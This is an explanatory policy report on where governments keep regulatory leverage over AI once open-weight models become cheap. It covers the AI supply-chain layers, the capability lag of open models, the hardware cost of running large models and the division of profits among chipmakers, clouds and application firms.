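# Where regulatory leverage remains once AI model weights become a cheap commodity

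## What is regulatory leverage, and why would cheap models change it?

Regulatory leverage is a government's ability to change how people build or use artificial intelligence (AI) by imposing duties or conditions, or denying access, somewhere in the supply chain. Much AI regulation places duties on the companies that train the largest models. Because there were few such companies and they kept their models on computers they controlled, rules for them covered most of what the technology could do. This approach weakens once anyone can download a capable model for free. A government that still wants to influence how people use the model then has to act through other companies, from chip makers to sellers of finished applications. The most profitable of these companies are not necessarily the easiest to regulate.

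### One request, from the application to the power station

Suppose an accountant asks a bookkeeping program to explain an odd entry in a client's ledger. The program is the application. Its maker built an interface and some standing instructions around a language model but does not run the model. The application sends the question over the internet to an inference provider, a company that runs a model, often one made by someone else, and sells its answers. Suppose the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer published the weights for anyone to download. The inference provider downloaded a copy months ago and has run it on rented machines ever since.

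Those machines are in a data centre owned by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers on which customers run what they like. Specialised AI chips inside them do the arithmetic that turns the question into an answer, using electricity from the grid or from a plant on the site. The chips are made in factories that depend on a few very specialised machines and on refined minerals such as gallium.

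The whole chain is called the AI stack, and each link is a layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a stack in which models depend on compute (processing power), compute on chips, and chips on electricity and minerals. Upstream means towards the minerals and downstream means towards the accountant. Different companies, often in different countries, control the layers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that "open" and "closed" describe a whole AI system poorly, because a developer can publish one component and keep another secret.

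The model's developer plays no part in the accountant's request. The developer of a closed model usually runs it too, or has a contract with whoever does, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model has no further role once it publishes the weights. If the accounting firm runs the downloaded model itself (self-hosting), there is no inference provider either, and if it also owns the hardware, there is no cloud provider. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed versions on consumer machines, where no cloud company can see them being used.

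### Why weights behave unlike chips or uranium

The inference provider downloaded a file of weights, the numbers that make up a model. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers by running huge quantities of data through the model. Inference uses the finished numbers to answer a request. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but there are so many answers that inference consumes most AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put inference at 90% of its workload. The paper also suggests that one running copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips.

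Weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A chip, by contrast, can serve only one customer at a time, and whoever houses it can unplug it.

Sastry and colleagues examine this difference by comparing AI with uranium. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could in principle monitor both, as they have monitored nuclear material for decades. The comparison no longer holds once a developer publishes the weights. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has rarely been enough to make one, because the builder still needs the enriched material. A person who downloads weights already has the product of the expensive step, and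 with moderate expertise can use it without the compute that went into training. Encryption may be a closer precedent. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA algorithm, a method of encoding messages.

### Few developers, few places to regulate

Current rules still reflect a time when "a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations" (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Ansari observes that both rules are triggered by training and impose no obligations on inference.

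Events in June 2026 showed how powerful the old arrangement can be. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21pm on 12 June. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. ABC News reported the shutdown within about seven hours of the letter (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls and access was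 back by 1 July.

No such letter would work on a model that people have already downloaded. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, and discontinue the model. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI cannot reverse.

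A developer cannot shut off copies of its model that other people run, and how much that matters depends on how cheap the models are. If downloadable models were poor, or very expensive to run, nearly everyone would stay with a few closed services, and a rule for those services would still cover most use. But as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with lower-priced models that customers can host themselves, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Low prices probably also weaken an older threat, shutting a company out of a market, because a developer that earns nothing in a country has little to lose there.

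Western governments face a further difficulty because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese by Hedlin's count, including versions of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. The US and the EU cannot order the developers of these models to stop publishing them, though the Chinese government could. Webster thinks the Chinese government is still undecided. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability".

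The old assumption still partly holds, however. Three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production use of models through APIs (interfaces that let one program call another), according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for the AI company Reflection. The figure excludes models that companies download and run on their own hardware, so the three providers' share of all use is presumably lower. Even so, a rule that bound only those three would affect a great deal of ordinary business.

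### Four properties that make compute governable

If regulating developers is no longer enough, regulators would need another layer to target. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, proposed compute and gave four reasons.

Compute is detectable because training frontier models takes thousands of chips in large buildings with conspicuous power supplies. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

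The group rated the other ingredients of AI on the same properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

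The "high" at the bottom of the last column reflects the older assumption that few companies make good models. That scarcity was almost the only reason regulators could govern models. Each additional developer of a competitive model lowers the rating. Publishing a model's weights also lowers the "medium" for excludability, because a company can control who has a file only while the file is secret.

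Compute's high ratings depend on scale, because a warehouse of chips is much easier to find than a laptop. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect compute controls to work less well on small deployments, "especially when model weights are readily available". They also expect the compute needed for any given level of ability to keep falling, which would move increasingly capable systems below the scale an inspector could notice.

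### Three further tests

Those properties show whether a government could gain leverage over a layer, but not what it could do with that leverage. This report therefore adds three tests, on jurisdiction, discrimination and speed, and applies them to every layer alongside the four from Sastry and colleagues.

A government has jurisdiction over a layer if its own law can reach it. Akimitsu finds that supply is most concentrated far upstream, where antitrust authorities cannot act because the companies and refineries are under foreign or state control. That leaves export controls and industrial policy. A data centre, by contrast, falls under the law of the place where it is built, and it needs permits and a grid connection. Customers can still move their work elsewhere, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that some might choose the compute provider least able to monitor them.

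Discrimination here means the ability to distinguish harmful use from harmless use at a given layer. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a cancer researcher as for a malware writer, and the electricity meter records only a total. Sastry and colleagues concede that no hardware mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI". More information is available downstream, where an inference provider can, at least technically, read the requests, and the maker of a bookkeeping program knows what the program is for. However, Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

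Speed is how soon an order takes effect. The June directive did very well on speed and badly on discrimination. It worked within hours, but it cut off every user of two models when the government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was one technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Export controls on chips act far more slowly because chips already delivered keep working. Buyers also have time to adapt. Sastry and colleagues describe them smuggling chips or renting them abroad in the short run and, over the longer run, building a supply chain that avoids the controlling country.

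A layer that does well on the four properties will often do badly on discrimination. Chips are easy to count partly because they are general-purpose hardware, but this also means regulators can learn little from a count about what the chips' owners are doing.

### Kinds of lever, and what they are for

At any layer, a government can try to deny an input, require conduct or gather information. It denies an input when it refuses a licence to export chips or orders a cloud provider to drop a customer. It requires conduct when it makes a company test a model before release or block certain requests. It gathers information when it makes cloud providers identify their large customers and keep records, a duty called "know your customer" or KYC. Akimitsu borrows a similar distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, between a "chokepoint effect", by which a state shuts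 adversaries out of a network, and a "panopticon effect", by which it learns from what flows through the network.

The levers depend on one another. The Commerce Department wanted to deny two models to some people, but Anthropic lacked the information to identify those people, so everyone was denied access. A regulator can require conduct only if it can identify a party who will comply, and with open weights it is often unclear who that should be. Ansari distinguishes the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the end user, and the fine-tuner who retrains a copy and may remove its safeguards. In the accountant's case, these could be four parties in different countries who don't know one another.

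How strong a lever is also depends on the government's aim, which may be to prevent misuse, slow a rival state, protect consumers or limit market power. Restricting chip exports might slow a rival that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but it does nothing to stop a fraudster running a small model on a home computer. A rule that lenders must explain automated refusals protects borrowers whichever model the lender used, but it would not slow a rival state. Nobel and colleagues show that opening a single component can advance one goal and damage another. Publishing a model's weights, for example, loosens the hold of a few large developers but also gives the model to people they would have refused. Cheap models may therefore help a competition authority limit market power.

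Commentators disagree about where to regulate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary on a law-and-economics site, argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and says the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the layers with so few suppliers that losing access stops whatever depends on them. Gomes puts more hope in safeguards built into the hardware, because a downloaded model can run without a central provider, but he does not think hardware is enough. He considers four kinds of remedy for five threats, which range from the removal of safeguards to the evasion of sanctions. None of the four remedies addresses every threat: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability all leave gaps. He offers no software remedy for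 sanctions evasion, for example, and liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse.

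## How close are models to being a commodity, and what does it take to run one?

A commodity is a good whose versions from different sellers are close substitutes, so competition pushes its price towards its cost. If AI models are commodities, a customer who dislikes one developer's terms can switch to another developer's model or a free download, and a rule that binds one developer changes little. Open-weight models are now good and cheap enough for much everyday work, but the newest closed models are still better, and customers still pay extra for them.

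### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model on public sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

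This lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Lags at release show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Other general measures give similar figures but disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Edwards and Emberson (2026), using an index from their research group, Epoch AI, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). yaroslavvb (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) estimates that the gap shrank from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

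Such tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests). Open models trailed by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune their models to public questions, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, where the leading closed models did best.

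In cybersecurity the gap is wider. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. It scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), so it was six to seven months behind. By then, the top closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Much of the difference from Epoch's estimate comes from the date each group counted back from. AISI used each open model's release date, while Epoch used October, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. By AISI's method,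 GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

A model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. When developers fix a security flaw, the fix is often public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For a government worried about this kind of misuse, whether GLM-5.3 can produce such attacks matters more than how far it trails the best model.

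### What has happened to prices

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that, as of 24 September 2026, OpenAI still charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 but $8 for o3, its stronger successor.

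Prices fell again in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest closed models in July, costs $20 per million output tokens, a third less than the older GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's most expensive tier did not get cheaper. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $168, while GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro cost $180. List prices are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because some models generate far more tokens than others to reach an answer.

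How much a customer saves by choosing an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind Firefox, put the best open model in September three points behind the leading closed model on an Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price. Against Fable 5, the open model was two points behind at 30% of the price. For routine work, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its report also sets out where open models still trail.

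### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

The best public evidence on buyers comes from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one interface. Developers there can switch models by changing little more than a name in their code, so if models were commodities, the signs should appear there first.

Cheap models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter. The platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, up from about 7 trillion in the same week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. One small DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of those. The other three models in the top nine were American and processed 19 trillion tokens,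 and one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is also open-weight.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that after R1 appeared, the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from the four top US laboratories fell from 64% to 23%. Those models' weekly volume still rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Cheap models seem mostly to have added new uses rather than replaced closed models in existing ones.

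According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), open-weight models earned only about 15% of the dollars spent on OpenRouter, though their share of tokens was roughly three times that. 陈 (2026) breaks down spending by task in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a report on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn. In the largest category, writing software, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

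OpenRouter's users don't behave like buyers in a commodity market, who leave a seller that charges more than the others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found almost no overall relation between a model's price and how much people used it. Users tended to give closed models the valuable tasks and open models large volumes of low-value ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that most applications used a single model in the latest month of its data, and only 35.8% used two or more. The models may differ in ways that matter to these users, or the users may not have bothered to switch.

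Users are still moving towards cheaper models. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% between March and July 2026, as Chinese open models grew to more than half of usage. That figure reflects which models people chose as well as what sellers charged, so it overstates the fall in the price of any one model.

OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its data exclude developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global. Its customers chose a service built for comparing models, so they are probably more price-sensitive than most. The Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter is therefore compatible with the 88% share that the World Economic Forum article gives three providers, because that figure covers large firms with contracts.

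### Last year's abilities are the commodity

Much of the disagreement over whether models are commodities disappears when people specify which year's capabilities they mean. Several companies now sell models that match the best of a year ago, and a model that good can also be downloaded for free, but only two or three companies offer today's best capabilities, and they charge a premium.

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, while the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At any given time, closed models can therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, and that closed models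 keep an advantage on tasks of eight to 12 hours until open ones catch up about four months later. An investor who spoke to Axios expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests, with the other 5% going to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The remaining 5% might still be worth a great deal, and what it includes keeps changing. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will win repetitive office work. It also predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead where they can train directly on user feedback, which developers of open-weight models get little of. An earlier Interconnects review of the field described open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

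Mozilla's figures give some reason to doubt that this will last. It estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the rates may well not hold. Some of the open models' speed may come from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, and distillation helps less as the gap narrows. Published scores may also understate the laboratories' lead because, as Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached these levels earlier with private models.

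The supply of open models is also fragile. Of the 324 that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every earlier open model. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists four key open-weight releases between January and August 2026, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot. Few firms have the chips and money to train models at this level. If those firms stopped publishing, existing downloads would still work but would soon be outdated. At the pace Mozilla measured, a year later closed models would be handling tasks four and a half times as long, and the free models would be a poorer substitute for them.

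Rules for the leading closed developers still cover the newest abilities, but only for some months, until open-weight developers match them. A safety test before release can delay a dangerous ability or give defenders time to prepare, but it cannot keep the ability scarce once an open-weight model has it too.

### The memory needed to run Kimi K3

Downloading a model costs nothing, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 as the largest open model yet, but conceded in the announcement on the Kimi website that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026).

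The weights have to sit in fast memory next to the processors, so the first thing to work out is how much room they take up. At 4 bits per parameter, and 8 bits to a byte:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Four bits per parameter is very coarse. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes. Users often compress models themselves and lose some quality, but Moonshot releases K3 already at 4 bits. NVIDIA (2026) lists the format as MXFP4 and explains that Moonshot trained the model to work at that precision from the fine-tuning stage onward. This leaves little room to shrink it further without losing quality. The download exceeds 1.4 terabytes partly because MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each block of numbers, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains.

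A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for a popular program that serves models, estimates a total of at least 1,680 gigabytes. The table compares that with the memory in Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, and in servers built around Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

| Hardware | Memory | Share of the 1,680 GB that K3 needs |
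|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 consumer card | 32 GB | 2% |
| One server with eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | 67% |
| Two such servers, 16 chips | 2,256 GB | 134% |

Even an eight-chip H200 server is too small to run Kimi-K3. The vLLM guide recommends joining two of these servers with a fast network link, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports running the model on that setup. Eight of the newer GB300 chips, which have more memory, are enough, though the guide advises several servers for commercial traffic.

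K3's design reduces the arithmetic needed to run it but not the memory. It is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its parameters belong to 896 separate blocks called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion parameters, about 4% of the total, are used for a given token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. The active 4% alone takes up 52 gigabytes, more than the consumer card holds.

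The weights could also be kept on an ordinary computer's disk, with the experts loaded as they are needed. Each token requires reading 52 gigabytes, which takes about five seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, a good speed for a home drive. A page of text would take nearly an hour and a half, and a hard question could take days because K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would help somewhat. Even so, this would be too slow for a business, though perhaps not for someone who wants only a few answers and needs to keep the questions private.

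Buying the proper hardware costs about $740,000, according to Featherless, a company that sells hosted access to models and so has a reason to make ownership look expensive. Smaller open models are far cheaper to run. Featherless also describes a customer that runs GLM-5.2 on four rented chips for $7,592 a month. The same work would have cost about $150,000 a month at the price of Anthropic's closed Opus model. Many firms but hardly any households could afford the rented chips. Most people who use a model of K3's size will either go through an inference provider, which can spread the cost of its servers over thousands of customers, or rent machines from a cloud company. Either way, a government could regulate the company they rely on.

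### How soon the same ability fits on one card

Other models are much smaller. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32-gigabyte card can hold at most 64 billion parameters, and fewer in practice. Models of that size keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that models small enough for a consumer card matched the performance the best models had reached at most a year earlier. American companies supply some of these small models too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Google's Gemma, both of which include versions for ordinary hardware.

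The finding is more than a year old and rests on benchmarks, which have the weaknesses already described. A small model also has less room to store facts, so it may match a larger one on a reasoning test but know much less. The one-year figure is therefore better evidence about skills that tests measure well, such as mathematics, than about general usefulness.

If the pattern still holds, a model with a new ability becomes free to download about four months after that ability first appears in a closed model, and one that runs on a home computer follows about eight months later. During those eight months, running the ability at a practical speed requires a server, and a government can look for the companies that own or rent out servers. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 passed the level of cybersecurity skill that GPT-5.4 had reached in March. A model of similar skill would then fit on a gaming card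 by about March 2027, though Epoch's finding concerned general performance, and cyber skills might take longer.

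## Who earns the money when models are cheap?

A company that downloads a free model still has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity that run it. The makers of chips and memory currently earn the largest profits in the AI stack because demand exceeds supply. But those profits are a poor guide to where governments have leverage. Gallium producers, for example, earn very little, yet a ban on exporting the metal could delay production of far more expensive hardware.

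### Why profit moves to scarce complements

Two goods are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people want more of both. If suppliers of the other good cannot quickly make more of it, they can raise their prices and earn a rent, which is profit above what competition would allow.

The economist David Teece argued in his 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. EMI lost the market to competitors such as General Electric and left it within about eight years. Open weights are about as easy to copy as an invention can be, so by Teece's reasoning the profit should go to the owners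 of whatever turns weights into a working service.

Software companies had a similar experience in the 1990s, when many feared that free programs would wipe out their profits. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, describes how they adapted. Free web-server programs helped the commercial internet grow, which created demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Microsoft had been openly hostile to the free operating system Linux but came to support it on its own cloud. Amazon built a business running open-source programs that others had written.

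Nvidia gains from cheap models in the same way, because they all need chips. It publishes both the weights and the training data for some of its own models, the Nemotron family. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open weights, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing.

But profit doesn't always move to another layer. If the complement is also easy to supply, competition lowers its price too, and customers keep the savings. Inference providers face this risk. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, explains that free programs such as vLLM and SGLang now give any provider much of the technology for running models efficiently. The best providers still have an edge in kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to perform each operation,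 but that edge is shrinking. On Nvidia's H100 chip, an independent kernel reached 60% of the theoretical top speed when Nvidia's own software reached 32%. On the next generation of chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, and Nvidia soon caught up.

Some providers protect their profits by making it hard for customers to leave. Fireworks, one of the largest, lets customers retrain open models on their own data but does not let them export the resulting weights. These customised models account for 95% of the tokens it processes. A customer can start with a free model and end up dependent on one company. Baseten, a competitor, advertises that it lets customers keep their weights.

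Companies that sell paid models also keep their profits if free weights are a poor substitute. Most customers want a service that includes the software around the model, access to current information, enough servers, and a contract with a company they can hold liable, none of which come with a file of weights. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

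Developers that sell little besides a model are in the weakest position. Alibaba and Tencent can give models away and earn money from their other businesses. A developer without such a business may eventually have to stop publishing its weights. Taboga points out that this weakens the comparison with open-source software, much of which volunteers wrote. Companies paid for the expensive training runs behind open-weight models and had commercial reasons for giving the results away.

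### What companies at each layer report

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what a company sold. Operating margin also subtracts research, administration and other running costs, but not interest or tax.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% and operating income of $77.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had a gross margin of 66.4% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). SK hynix, which makes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, had an operating margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

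The figures for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, come from *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026). Those for Anthropic come from its filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

| Company | Layer | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Quarter to 25 October | $115.8 billion | Operating margin 67% |
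| TSMC | Chip-making | July to September | $46.7 billion | Operating margin 58.7% |
| SK hynix | Memory | July to September | About $79 billion | Operating margin 80% |
| CoreWeave | Specialist cloud | July to September | $3.7 billion | Operating margin 6%, net loss $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic | Closed models | First half | $16.3 billion | Net loss $80.7 billion |

SK hynix shows how much a chipmaker's profits depend on scarcity. Memory chips were long a standard example of a commodity, and the company made an operating loss as recently as 2023. Its operating margin was about 47% in the third quarter of 2025 and 80% a year later. According to Nam, the company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and customers have signed long-term contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. These figures cover all its memory, including chips for ordinary servers, and TSMC likewise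 makes chips for phones as well as for AI.

Nvidia may be giving up a little of its margin. It expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, and its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. More expensive memory could be part of the reason, though a new generation of chips often costs more to make at first. TSMC's gross margin, for example, fell from the previous quarter because it shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

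CoreWeave's small operating profit did not cover its $846 million in interest payments for the quarter. Larger cloud companies have done much better. Amazon's cloud division reported an operating margin of about 35% in the third quarter of 2025, though that business includes much more than AI. Power companies do not usually say what they earn from data centres. Constellation, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the US, made a net profit of about 16% of its revenue in 2024.

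Anthropic's net loss does not show whether the company makes or loses money on each answer it sells, because a net loss can include changes in the accounting value of a company's securities as well as its running costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls the business thriving but points to its $441 billion of commitments, 27 times its revenue for the half-year.

Even less is public about inference providers that run open models. Activant Capital reports that Together AI and Fireworks each have annualized revenue of more than $1 billion, but neither company publishes its margins.

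### Following $100 from the customer to the power company

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, has estimated how a customer's payment divides between the layers. Power companies charge by the kilowatt-hour, cloud companies by the hour of chip time and application companies often by the task, so Tunguz converted their prices to dollars per watt of computing capacity per year. In his example, the customer pays an application company $25 per watt. The application company pays an inference provider $15, the provider pays a specialist cloud company $9, and the cloud company pays about $2 in rent, of which about 80 cents goes to electricity.

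The table scales his figures to $100 of customer spending.

| Layer | Receives | Pays to the next layer | Keeps | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100 | $60 | $40 | Assumed gross margin of 40% |
| Inference provider | $60 | $36 | $24 | Model of one system running an open-weight-style service |
| Specialist cloud | $36 | $8 | $28, before paying for chips | CoreWeave's average revenue per watt |
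| Data-centre owner | $8 | $3 | $5 | Published leases and rents |
| Power company | $3 | Not counted | $3, before its own costs | Electricity bills in company filings |

Applications, inference providers and specialist clouds together keep $92 of the customer's $100, so Tunguz estimates that these three layers take 92% of gross profit. He acknowledges a sizeable margin of error. His definition of gross profit is also unusual. The second-to-last column adds up to the full $100, as if nobody in the chain had bought equipment or fuel. Tunguz counts the whole electricity bill as the power company's share. He also states the cloud's share before depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of equipment over the years it is in use, so chip makers do not appear.

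CoreWeave's accounts can be used to add these costs back. Depreciation and amortisation, a similar charge for assets such as software, took up 52% of its revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, they come to $18.60 of the $36 that the cloud receives, so two thirds of the $28 that Tunguz assigns to the cloud is the cost of its equipment. After other running costs, the cloud has an operating profit of about $2, which interest of $8.30 turns into a loss.

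Some of the $18.60 pays for buildings, cables and other companies' hardware. At current margins, Nvidia's operating profit would be about $8 if it received two thirds of the $18.60, and about $12 if it received all of it. Either amount is several times the cloud's $2. TSMC and the memory makers would also earn something from what Nvidia pays them.

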